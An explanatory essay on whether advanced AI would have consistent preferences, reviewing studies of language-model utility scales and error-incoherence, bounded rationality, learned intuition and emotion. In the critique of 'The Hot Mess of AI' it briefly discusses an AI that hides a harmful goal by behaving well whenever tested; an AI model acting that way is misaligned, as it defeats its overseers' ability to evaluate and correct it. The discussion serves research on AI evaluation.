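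A very capable AI would not necessarily avoid exploitation. A money pump needs somebody to operate it, and most inconsistent people never meet one. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists what has to happen before an agent corrects itself. The agent has to detect the inconsistency, which may be spread across thousands of preferences. The likely loss has to be large enough to be worth the trouble. The agent also has to treat the loss as a reason to change, rather than conclude that losing three dollars must be good because it wanted each trade. Finally, it has to be able to alter its own preferences.

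Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the best defence of a weaker conclusion. She accepts that any behaviour could be consistent with some utility function, so the theorems can't rule any behaviour out. But she argues that they can still make some kinds of behaviour much more likely than others.

Her main example is an AI assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a dollar off for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. Although an observer could suppose that the assistant wanted exactly this series of purchases, the assistant and the people who built it have a reason to change it if its internal processes favour better memberships and lower prices but weigh them differently each time. Grace compares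 this to two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but only the second couple has a disagreement to resolve, and they will probably drive off once they do.

She thinks that such changes usually make an agent better at pursuing goals. Suppose an agent is sometimes willing to trade ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen. If it becomes consistent, it will more likely settle on a rate of about twelve than start to value one particular sequence of red and blue balls. It will then want roughly what it wanted before and waste less in getting it.

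Competition could have the same effect even if no agent examines itself. In the comments on Shah's post, one reader imagined a classroom stock market in which the pupils don't care about their pretend money and trade only to make prices hit funny numbers like 69 and 666. Another reader answered that those pupils would soon run out of money, leaving the market to anyone who traded consistently. This is a good reply when agents compete for resources they need to keep acting. It applies much less to an AI system that a company runs and pays for.

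Grace leaves open how strong the pressure is. She points out that after hundreds of thousands of years, people still make inconsistent choices like those Kahneman and Tversky recorded. AI might change much faster, because developers can adjust a system in ways that nobody can adjust a person. But the pressure could be too weak to matter in many cases, particularly where working out a consistent value for everything would be a bigger burden than making the occasional bad trade.

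### What happens inside the agent

Even a perfect expected-utility maximiser doesn't have to calculate expected utility, because the theorem concerns only the pattern of its preferences.

Suppose two ferry captains have to decide each morning whether to sail. A safe crossing is worth 10 to each of them, a crossing in a storm is worth −100, and staying in port is worth 0. If the chance of a storm is p, the expected utility of sailing is:

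10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p

This is above zero when p is less than about 9%. The first captain calculates it from the forecast and sails whenever it is positive. The second never does sums. She looks at the sky and the water, and stays in port if she feels too uneasy. Long experience has tuned her unease so that it becomes too strong when the chance of a storm reaches about 9%. The two captains make the same choices every morning, so if one is an expected-utility maximiser, the other is too, even though the second relies on intuition and is guided by a kind of fear.

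Some emotions would be harder to reconcile with consistency. Suppose an agent pays a dollar to swap tea for coffee whenever it is cheerful, and a dollar to swap back whenever it is gloomy. If its moods change for no reason and it doesn't care about matching its drink to its mood, it keeps losing money for nothing. But wanting soup on a cold day and ice cream on a hot one is consistent, because soup on a cold day and soup on a hot day are different outcomes. A pressure towards consistency would therefore tend to remove moods that shift an agent's preferences at random, but it would give the agent no reason to remove a fear that rises with danger or an affection that lasts.

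Explicit reasoning doesn't guarantee consistency either. The renter compared her flats on three clear criteria, counted the wins correctly and applied the same rule every time, and following that rule cost her three dollars.

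## Whether more capable systems behave more consistently

In theory, capable agents face some pressure to become consistent, but the theory doesn't show how strong that pressure is. The two best-known projects to measure consistency in language models seem to disagree. One found that larger models' preferences fit a single scale of value more closely. The other found that models make less consistent mistakes the longer they reason, and that larger models' mistakes aren't reliably more consistent.

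### Fitting a scale to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these outcomes to 23 language models and asked which one each model would prefer, allowing only the answer "A" or "B". They asked about the same pair several times, in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. There are nearly 125,000 possible pairs, so a program picked the ones likely to be most informative.

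The researchers then looked for a single scale that would reproduce these choices. Each outcome x has an average utility, μₓ, and a variance, σₓ², which allows the model's answers to differ from one attempt to the next. The chance that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ uses the normal bell curve to turn the gap between two utilities into a probability. Suppose the parrot has an average utility of 1, the property right has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The fraction is then 1, and the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time.

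Mazeika and colleagues tested each scale by using it to predict choices that they had not used to build it. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. Larger models also had fewer cycles like the one in the renter's preferences among her three flats. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle among three options 25% of the time, while the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time.

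The larger models also came closer to maximising expected utility. They valued gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, closer to the probability-weighted value of the prizes than smaller models did. In another test, the models answered open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility on their own scale more than 60% of the time.

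But one result fits less well with growing consistency. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different sum up to five years later. Larger models' choices increasingly followed a hyperbolic curve, as people's often do. In a simple version of this curve, a payment's value is its amount divided by one plus the number of months until it arrives. An agent that values money this way prefers $100 today, worth 100, to $150 next month, worth 75. If both payments are delayed by ten months, they are worth about 9 and 12.5, so it prefers the $150. Ten months later it will prefer the $100, and somebody could charge it a fee each time it switches. The researchers didn't offer the models the same choice again later, so the experiment doesn't show that they would switch.

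### Order, wording and context

Models are often sensitive to details that shouldn't matter, and fitting a scale to their answers can hide this. For example, if a model always answers "A", whatever the options are, and researchers ask about each pair in both orders, the model picks each outcome half the time and the two come out equal on the scale. Averaging removes the effect of order from the scale, but the model's answers still depend on which option comes first.

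*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), which examines models' taste in films, cites earlier findings that models become less consistent when the order of the answers is swapped or a statement is negated. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes similar problems with questionnaires written for people. It also notes that the coherence in Mazeika's results persisted when the questions were translated into seven languages, rephrased, relabeled, or preceded by unrelated text. The paper focuses on a bigger change, the setting in which the model is used, and argues that this can change the model's preferences. A model might have one stable scale as a tutor and a different one as a salesman.

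*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a single model may have several rankings and draw on different ones at different times. The renter's example shows how this could produce a cycle. Her rankings of the flats by rent, size and commute were each consistent, and her preferences became cyclical only when she combined them.

### Whether models work for what they prefer

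A scale can predict a model's answers without showing that the model wants anything. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first repeated the earlier measurement and again found that the models' choices were consistent. The fitted scales correctly predicted 94% of the choices the researchers had held back.

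They then told each model that it was writing for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's essay won. This outcome was sometimes near the top of the model's own scale and sometimes near the bottom. Three other models compared the essays without seeing which outcome the sponsor had promised. Zhou and Ackerman did the same with grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations.

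The work done for a preferred outcome won 51% of the comparisons, no better than chance. The models could have done better, because their work won 77% of the time when the researchers stressed that the competition was important and the model had to perform well. They also responded to the promised outcome, because their work got worse when the sponsor promised to fund something harmful.

An expected-utility maximiser that cared about these outcomes and believed the promise should have tried harder for the ones it preferred. The models may not have believed the promise, or training may have taught them to do much the same work whatever they were promised. Either way, consistent answers to forced choices are weak evidence that a model will pursue what it ranks highly.

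### Separating consistent mistakes from random ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied mistakes instead of preferences. They wanted to know whether a very capable AI that failed would do so by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between each answer and that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10 and three systems each try four times:

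| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| 6, 14, 6, 14 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| 9, 11, 9, 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The first two systems have the same total error, but the first is wrong in the same way every time and the second is right on average. The third is far more accurate than either, but its error-incoherence is still 100%, because the measure depends only on the kind of mistakes a system makes, not their size.

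Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, a general-knowledge exam, real software problems, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities, and for software problems they recorded which tests each attempt passed.

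### Longer reasoning and larger models

In every kind of task, error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Models usually reason for longer about harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also split each model's attempts at the same question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the mistakes in the longer attempts were considerably less consistent.

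As Qwen3 models grew from under 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, they made fewer mistakes overall. Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance rather than bias, fell on easy questions. On the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. Bias shrank at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, but variance shrank much more slowly on the hard ones, so it made up more of the remaining error there.

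The researchers also trained very small models, with at most 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, the models' ability to head for the lowest point improved faster than their consistency in getting there.

Combining several attempts makes a system more consistent. If a system's bias² is 4 and its variance is 16, its total error is 20 and its error-incoherence is 80%. Averaging four independent attempts cuts the variance to 4, the total error to 8 and the error-incoherence to 50%. Averaging sixteen cuts the total error to 5 and the error-incoherence to 20%. Hägele and colleagues found this pattern when they averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to the science questions.

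A superintelligence could presumably run many copies of itself and combine their answers. But averaging doesn't remove their shared bias, so on a contested question it might only make a wrong answer more consistent. Combining answers is also of limited use when a system acts in the world, because many actions can't be undone and tried again.

### A survey of people, animals and companies

The paper builds on a small survey by one of its authors, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who had noticed that humans are very intelligent but often undermine their own plans. He asked volunteers to list 60 animals, famous people, organisations and AI models. Five researchers then ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. He did not tell them what he expected to find. Within each category, entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

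Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment, and the evidence is weak. All the raters knew him and had similar scientific backgrounds. They broadly agreed about intelligence, but their rankings of coherence differed widely. He also suggested that people may find it harder to see what a more intelligent creature is trying to do. A crow could be as purposeful as a sea anemone and still look more erratic because it does many more things. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* similarly argued that an agent may seem less coherent because it has stopped reacting mechanically to its surroundings, even if it is pursuing its goals more effectively.

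The survey also combined two different ideas in one question by asking how well a single fixed goal explained an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. A woman who practises medicine, plays the cello and campaigns for a new bus route has no single goal, but her activities don't conflict. A man who throws away his cigarettes every Sunday and buys more every Monday is undermining himself. Greater intelligence could easily give an entity more interests without making it undermine itself more.

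### The critics and the authors' replies

Many critics of *The Hot Mess of AI* objected to the word "incoherence". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is confused or works against itself. By the paper's measure, a broken program that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly coherent, and a superintelligence that makes one tiny random mistake a year is completely incoherent. Unpredictable behaviour can also be skilful. A good poker player bluffs at random moments because opponents would exploit a pattern.

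The authors accepted much of this. They agreed about the broken program and said calling the measure "coherence" had caused confusion. Their revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

Another critic doubted that the comparison of long and short attempts had accounted for the difficulty of the question. A short argument may support only one or two possible answers to a question, while a long one could support any of them. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the nature of the question, even if nothing went wrong in the model's reasoning. This is plausible, and the experiment can't rule it out. But it changes the explanation of the result more than its practical importance, because models that reason for a long time will still make less consistent mistakes.

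Critics also thought the conclusions went well beyond the data. One complained that the paper emphasised cases where larger models were more incoherent, although error-incoherence had stayed level or fallen in most of the experiments. An author replied that this depended on how each experiment was weighted, since the survey and the very small models both showed incoherence rising. But neither is a good guide to superintelligence, because the survey recorded opinions and the small models did a single artificial task. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent.

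Other critics pointed out that developers are working hard to build AI that can pursue a goal through very long tasks. If a task has 1,000 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish about 37% of such tasks, while one with 99.99% accuracy will finish about 90%. The authors replied that this kind of training reduces the number of failures but doesn't determine what the remaining ones are like. Both points are correct. But even if all the better system's failures are random, it still achieves its goal about nine times out of ten, so their randomness would do little to reassure someone who objects to that goal.

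The two sides also disagreed about an AI that deliberately hides a harmful goal. The authors said it would fail consistently, so its errors would count as bias. That is true if the tests catch it pursuing the goal. But if it behaves well whenever anyone tests it, its only visible errors will be ordinary mistakes, and it may look harmlessly inconsistent.

The researchers still expect measured trends to predict the behaviour of advanced AI better than thought experiments do. But they ran their experiments in summer 2025, and nobody seems to have published a repeat on models released in 2026.

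### How both findings can be true

Mazeika and colleagues treated variation between repeated answers as noise around a model's real preference, while Hägele and colleagues set out to measure that kind of variation. Suppose a model has a fixed ranking of outcomes and chooses the higher-ranked one in any pair 80% of the time. Its most frequent choices contain no cycles and fit a single scale perfectly. But if somebody asks it the same question twice, its answers will differ about a third of the time.

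This isn't the whole explanation, because Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models were more decisive when asked about the same pair repeatedly. Task length probably matters too. Mazeika and colleagues' forced choices required only a single letter, and Hägele and colleagues found that larger models' mistakes became more consistent on questions that needed little reasoning. The two projects therefore agree fairly well about short, easy questions, and differ mainly because Hägele and colleagues also studied hard questions and long tasks, where size helped consistency much less.

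A model could consistently say it would rather save a village than a painting, and still lose track of that goal partway through a long plan. It is reasonable to expect more capable systems to have stable preferences, but we need further evidence that they will act on them steadily. Sceptics can point to erratic failures in long tasks, but these don't show that a system lacks stable preferences, or that its failures will stay common enough to matter.

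## Why limited minds rely on intuition

An AI with perfectly consistent preferences would still have to work out what its evidence implied and which action would best serve those preferences. A purely logical agent, in the loose sense, would do all of this by explicit inference. No physical mind can do that, because as problems get larger, the number of inferences needed grows too fast for any computer to keep up.

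### What perfect reasoning would cost

In standard models of knowledge, a perfect reasoner believes everything that follows logically from its beliefs. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. A logically omniscient mathematician would know whether the Riemann hypothesis follows from the axioms she accepts as soon as she understood it. She would also know whether White can force a win at chess, because the rules determine the answer.

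Probability theory similarly requires every logical truth to have a probability of 1, so a mathematician who thinks the unproved Riemann hypothesis is 90% likely breaks the rules, even though her estimate is sensible. Even unlimited time would not fully solve the problem, because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement, whether it follows from given premises.

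Exact Bayesian reasoning also requires too much computation. Suppose a doctor describes a patient with 40 yes-or-no facts about symptoms, diseases and test results. These facts can combine in 2⁴⁰ ways, or about 1.1 trillion, and in general an exact reasoner needs a probability for each combination. A computer that handled a billion combinations a second would process them all in about 18 minutes. With 60 facts, it would need more than 36 years. With 100 facts, even a computer a million times faster would need about 40 million years.

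Most facts about a patient depend directly on only a few others, so a much shorter description is possible. If each fact depends directly on at most three others, 320 numbers are enough. But Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference from such descriptions is NP-hard, which means that a method that was fast in every case would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. Most computer scientists think none exists. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed three years later that guaranteeing a good approximation is NP-hard too.

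These results concern the worst cases, and many real problems are much easier. They mean that a limited mind can't count on answering all its questions this way, but they don't show that any particular question is too hard for it to answer.

### The best program for a given machine

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, argued from the 1950s that theories of rational choice should start from these limits, an approach he called bounded rationality. He observed that people often consider options only until they find one that is good enough. Someone who buys the first house that meets her needs may miss a better one, but she doesn't spend years looking.

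Simon's idea describes how limited minds behave, but it doesn't give a general standard for how well they could do. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), proposed one. They ask which program, out of all those that a particular machine can run, would get the best results:

best program = the program l with the highest V(l, M, E)

Here M is the machine, E is the environment, and V is the value of the outcome when M runs the program in E. Russell and Subramanian call an agent with such a program bounded-optimal.

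Russell and Subramanian's standard counts the time an agent spends thinking. A chess program could in principle find the right move every time by following every line of play to the end, but they point out that this might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, so the program would lose every tournament game on time. It could first work out which calculations were worth doing, but that would also take time, and so would deciding how to do it. At some point any agent has to choose what to think about next without reasoning about the choice. In people, emotion may partly guide this choice by making some matters feel urgent.

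Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads the address on each letter and has to send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three ways to read an address:

| Method | Time needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Glance | 1 second | 60% |
| Careful reading | 4 seconds | 90% |
| Full analysis | 20 seconds | 99% |

If a program sorting letters always has five seconds before the next one arrives, it does best by careful reading alone, because a full analysis would be more accurate but would not finish in time. If instead the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds, a program that only glances sorts 54% of letters correctly, and so does one that only reads carefully. A program that glances first, then reads carefully, and uses its best answer so far when time runs out gets 69% right, so the quick guess helps even though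 the program has a more accurate method.

A shortcut can be an explicit rule, such as sending every smudged letter to a clerk, rather than an intuition. Whether learned patterns make better shortcuts than written rules depends on the task, as AI researchers learned over decades of work.

### Explicit rules and their critics

Many early AI researchers tried to build intelligence from explicit logic. As Russell and Subramanian recount, John McCarthy proposed in 1958 that an agent should take any action it believes is guaranteed to achieve one of its goals. By the 1970s, programmers were interviewing doctors and other specialists and turning their knowledge into hundreds of if-then rules. Some of these expert systems worked well on narrow problems. But they failed on cases nobody had foreseen, and the specialists often couldn't state the rules they were supposed to be following.

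The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had expected this kind of trouble. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that skilled people see at once what matters in a situation, without following hidden rules. A rule for deciding what matters, he argued, would need further rules about when to apply it. His criticism of rule-based AI has held up well. He later accepted that neural networks, which learn from examples, avoided part of his objection, but he still doubted that they could generalise as people do without human bodies and needs. Language models have neither, yet they generalise much better than his argument suggested.

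Another argument was supposed to show that no machine could match a human mind. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that for any consistent set of mechanical rules strong enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement about numbers that the rules can't prove. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that because a person can see that this statement is true, the human mind can't be a machine. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989).

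The argument is weak because Gödel's statement is true only if the rules are consistent. A machine, like a person, can prove that the statement is true if the machine's rules are consistent. To go further than the machine, a person would have to know that the rules are consistent, and people have no infallible way to know this about a complicated system, least of all about their own reasoning.

Turing had given a different answer in a 1947 lecture, fourteen years before Lucas. He said that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent. Gödel's theorem limits a machine that asserts only what it can prove from fixed rules, but it doesn't apply in the same way to one that guesses, makes mistakes and corrects them, as mathematicians do. So if the theorem has any implication for advanced AI, it is that such an AI would benefit from fallible judgement.

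### Learned judgement in games

Chess shows what learned judgement adds to calculation. A typical position has about 35 legal moves. To see six moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, a program that checks everything has to examine 35⁶ positions, or about 1.8 billion. If it has learned to recognise promising moves and considers only the best three each time, it has to examine only 729. With the same effort as the full search, it could look 19 moves ahead. But it will miss any good move that doesn't look promising.

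Deep Blue relied mainly on calculation when it beat the world chess champion in 1997, and judged positions with a formula that people had written by hand. According to *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025), the chess skill of the people who wrote the formulas limited such programs. The board game Go was harder still, because it has about 250 legal moves in a typical position and nobody had managed to write a good formula for who was winning.

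AlphaGo, built by the AI company DeepMind, used learned networks for both problems. Its policy network, which suggested moves, learned first from about 30 million positions in strong players' games and then by playing against itself. A value network estimated who was winning, and a search looked ahead along the promising lines. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

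Even without the search, the policy network won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest freely available Go program. But AlphaGo could also depart from the network's initial suggestions. In the second game against Lee, it played the now-famous move 37, which it estimated a human player had only about a one in 10,000 chance of choosing.

AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, learned without any human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional program, examined 70 million. AlphaZero lost none of their 100 games, though critics thought the conditions had handicapped Stockfish.

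In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind removed almost all of the search. They used Stockfish to evaluate positions from ten million human games, then trained a 270-million-parameter network on the results. The network scores each legal move once and plays the best, without working through the replies. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports a rating of 2895 in fast games on the website Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues described as grandmaster level. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) avoids that description because the rating came from games against people, and the same network was rated only 2299 in a tournament against other programs.

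Researchers have since built stronger networks of this kind, but the best chess programs still search. In April 2026, one rating list had Stockfish at 3652 and Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero, at 3444. These ratings aren't directly comparable with Lichess's. Stockfish now uses a learned network to judge positions, but it still searches deeply. Even the networks that play without searching learned from the results of other programs' searches, so their intuition is partly stored calculation.

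### Intuition and reasoning inside language models

Nobody writes a language model's methods by hand, so researchers have to look inside the model to find them. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing down any steps. One path through the network estimates that the sum is near 92. A parallel path works out only the last digit, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

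When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own method for doing arithmetic internally. The fire lieutenant who credited his decision to extrasensory perception also gave a wrong account of how he had reached it.

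The model uses the same last-digit pattern in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as when it predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began publication around 1960. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the pattern for 6 plus 9 with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which is good evidence that the model relies on the pattern. But they got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so these examples may not be typical.

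A later study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found something more like deliberate reasoning in several Claude models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns of activity that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later, and named the set of these patterns the J-space. Typically only about 25 of them are active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's internal activity.

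Some kinds of reasoning depend on these patterns. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude Sonnet 4.5 activates the pattern for "spider", although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, replacing the pattern for the unstated step changed the answer as expected 70% of the time.

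Routine processing depends much less on the patterns. In one test, researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to.

Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the most active patterns together. The model could still tell positive text from negative and find answers in a passage. But at the strongest setting, its accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell almost to zero. It did much better on school mathematics problems when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly, probably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

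Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, a theory in neuroscience. According to the theory, a small amount of information becomes available to many parts of the brain at once, while most processing stays unconscious. The researchers don't claim that language models share the brain's architecture. Their main method detects only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, and they mostly study their own company's models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open one. The 10% figure doesn't measure how much of the model's thinking is deliberate, because a small part of the activity can have a large effect on what the model does. Still, the experiments suggest that a model reasons in steps about a few things while much of its other processing runs automatically.

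### When intuition deserves trust

A mind that has to use intuition may still have bad intuitions. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, and Gary Klein much of his studying skilled people such as the fire lieutenant. They expected to disagree about when to trust experts, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions. The situation has to contain reliable cues to what will happen, and the person needs enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

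Some nurses who care for very ill newborns meet both conditions. They could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers who questioned them closely identified the cues, some of which had never appeared in the medical literature. Stock pickers don't meet the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

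Feedback can also reinforce a wrong intuition. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with his fingers and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was infecting them himself. His predictions kept coming true, so he had no reason to doubt his intuition. Confidence is therefore a poor guide, because a wrong intuition can feel exactly like a right one.

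Contested factual questions often meet neither condition. Nobody has watched hundreds of pandemics begin and then learned where each one came from, and no historian will find out whether her hunch about Richard III was right. Kahneman and Klein considered long-term political events about as unpredictable as share prices. Superforecasters have since shown skill at forecasts of up to about a year, but unlike the historian, they get regular feedback.

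Where feedback exists, an AI can get far more practice than any person. AlphaZero played about 44 million training games of chess in nine hours. A system with that much practice might learn cues too faint for people to notice. But practice doesn't help if nobody knows the answers. Training on human approval could also mislead a model, as the doctor's rounds misled him.

### Whether more computing power changes the balance

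Someone who expects advanced AI to be mostly logical could agree that all this describes present minds. But if intuition is a way to save effort, a mind with vastly more computing power should need less of it. It could calculate where people have to guess, and write a program for any problem that needed exact answers. A model that adds approximately without tools can already use a calculator. It can also use Lean to check a proof of 17 million lines, so nobody has to rely on the model's intuition that the proof is correct.

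Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Kahneman and Klein's own article. They cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, that compared experts' judgements with those of a formula or other mechanical method. The mechanical method was more accurate in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with no difference in the other 65. In another study, 29 clinicians made diagnoses from personality tests, and the psychologist Lewis Goldberg built a simple formula to imitate each clinician. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians, because a formula always gives the same answer for the same case.

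These are strong results, but such formulas need many similar cases with known outcomes, and someone has to decide which facts to include. Few contested questions have either many solved cases or an agreed list of relevant facts.

More computing power also helps explicit search less than one might expect. In the chess example, a thousand times more power lets the program that checks every legal move search about two moves deeper, while the program that checks only three moves at each turn can search about six moves deeper. Good judgement about where to look therefore becomes more valuable as power increases, and developers can also use the extra power to train larger networks with better judgement.

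The same applies to proofs. Lean checks every step explicitly, but a prover still has to choose those steps from an enormous number of valid ones, and a language model makes many of those choices by learned judgement. An advanced AI could therefore find its arguments by intuition and still present only strictly logical ones. That might satisfy many people who want AI to be logical, because an argument they can check is useful however the AI found it.

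The balance will probably vary by subject. A formal proof can replace intuition in mathematics, but Wilf and Miller disagreed mainly about which numbers to multiply. Even a superintelligence would have to estimate those numbers from similar outbreaks, and there have been very few.

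## What emotion does, and whether an advanced AI would have it

A mind that can't think about everything at once has to decide when to drop one task and turn to another. Some researchers believe that emotion controls much of this switching in people and animals. If they are right, an advanced AI might need something similar, in which case it would not be purely logical in the everyday sense, however well it reasoned.

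When a child runs into the road, fear makes a daydreaming driver pay attention, look at the child and brake. She also experiences the fear. A functional emotion is an internal state that affects behaviour as an emotion does, and engineers could test whether a self-driving car has one by checking how the state changes what the car does. A felt emotion is an experience, and there is no agreed test for whether a machine has any. Researchers who argue that AI would have emotions usually mean functional ones.

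### Interrupting one goal for another

Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, made an early version of the argument, starting from the same limits on thought that led him to bounded rationality. He described the nervous system as a processor that works on one thing at a time, in an animal that has many needs and can't predict when a threat or an opportunity will appear. Such a processor needs a way to end work on each goal, so that no goal takes up all its time, and a way to interrupt itself when something urgent happens. Simon thought this interruption mechanism would have the properties people usually ascribe to emotion.

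Suppose a warehouse robot packs boxes and has to watch for sixty dangers, such as smoke, a low battery or a person stepping into its path. If it takes one second to check for each danger, checking for all of them once a minute leaves no time for packing. A better design runs crude sensors in the background and stops the packing only when one of them reacts strongly. The robot then responds to the danger before working out the details, much as a frightened person does.

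*Why robots will have emotions* (Sloman and Croucher, 1981) explains emotion by how motives interact. When something fulfils or threatens one motive, it can disturb the thinking that serves another. If the packing robot learns that its battery may not last until it reaches the charger, that worry might keep interrupting its planning for the next box. Nobody would have to program anxiety separately, because the disturbance would follow from having several motives and limited attention. In an online discussion in 1990, Sloman agreed with another researcher that emotions may emerge from whatever a system has to do to survive in the real world.

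Simon's argument is a reason to think that something like emotion would be useful to an advanced AI. On Sloman and Croucher's account, however, an AI might have emotional disturbances that did it no good, and its designers might try to remove them.

### Damasio and the four decks

In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. They did well on intelligence tests but made terrible decisions about work, money and other people. When Damasio offered one patient two dates for his next appointment, the man spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against each. Damasio finally suggested the second date, and the man agreed at once.

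Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. When someone considers an option that has hurt them before, the brain reproduces some of the bodily reaction that followed, such as a tight stomach. This marks the option as bad, often before the person has compared its pros and cons. Someone without these signals can still reason, but has to weigh every option deliberately.

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues tested the idea with a card game, now known as the Iowa Gambling Task. Players choose 100 cards from four decks, without knowing how many choices they will get. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty:

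| Deck | Payment per card | Penalties in every ten cards | Result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players usually start with A and B and then move to C and D. Patients with ventromedial damage tend to stay with A and B until they have lost heavily.

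In a 1997 version, the researchers measured tiny changes in sweating and stopped the game every so often to ask players what they thought was going on. The ten healthy players began to avoid decks A and B, and to sweat slightly when about to reach for them, before they could say that anything was wrong with those decks. They reported a hunch by about the fiftieth card, and seven could explain the game by about the eightieth. The six patients never sweated in anticipation. Three of them eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them.

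The researchers famously claimed that feeling guided players before knowledge did, but this finding depended on how they had asked about knowledge. They used broad questions, such as asking players to say everything they knew about the game. In 2004 the psychologists Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the game with twenty healthy players and asked them to rate each deck and estimate what it would pay. Players who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better. They identified the good decks more reliably in their answers than in their choices, so an unconscious feeling was not necessary to explain those choices.

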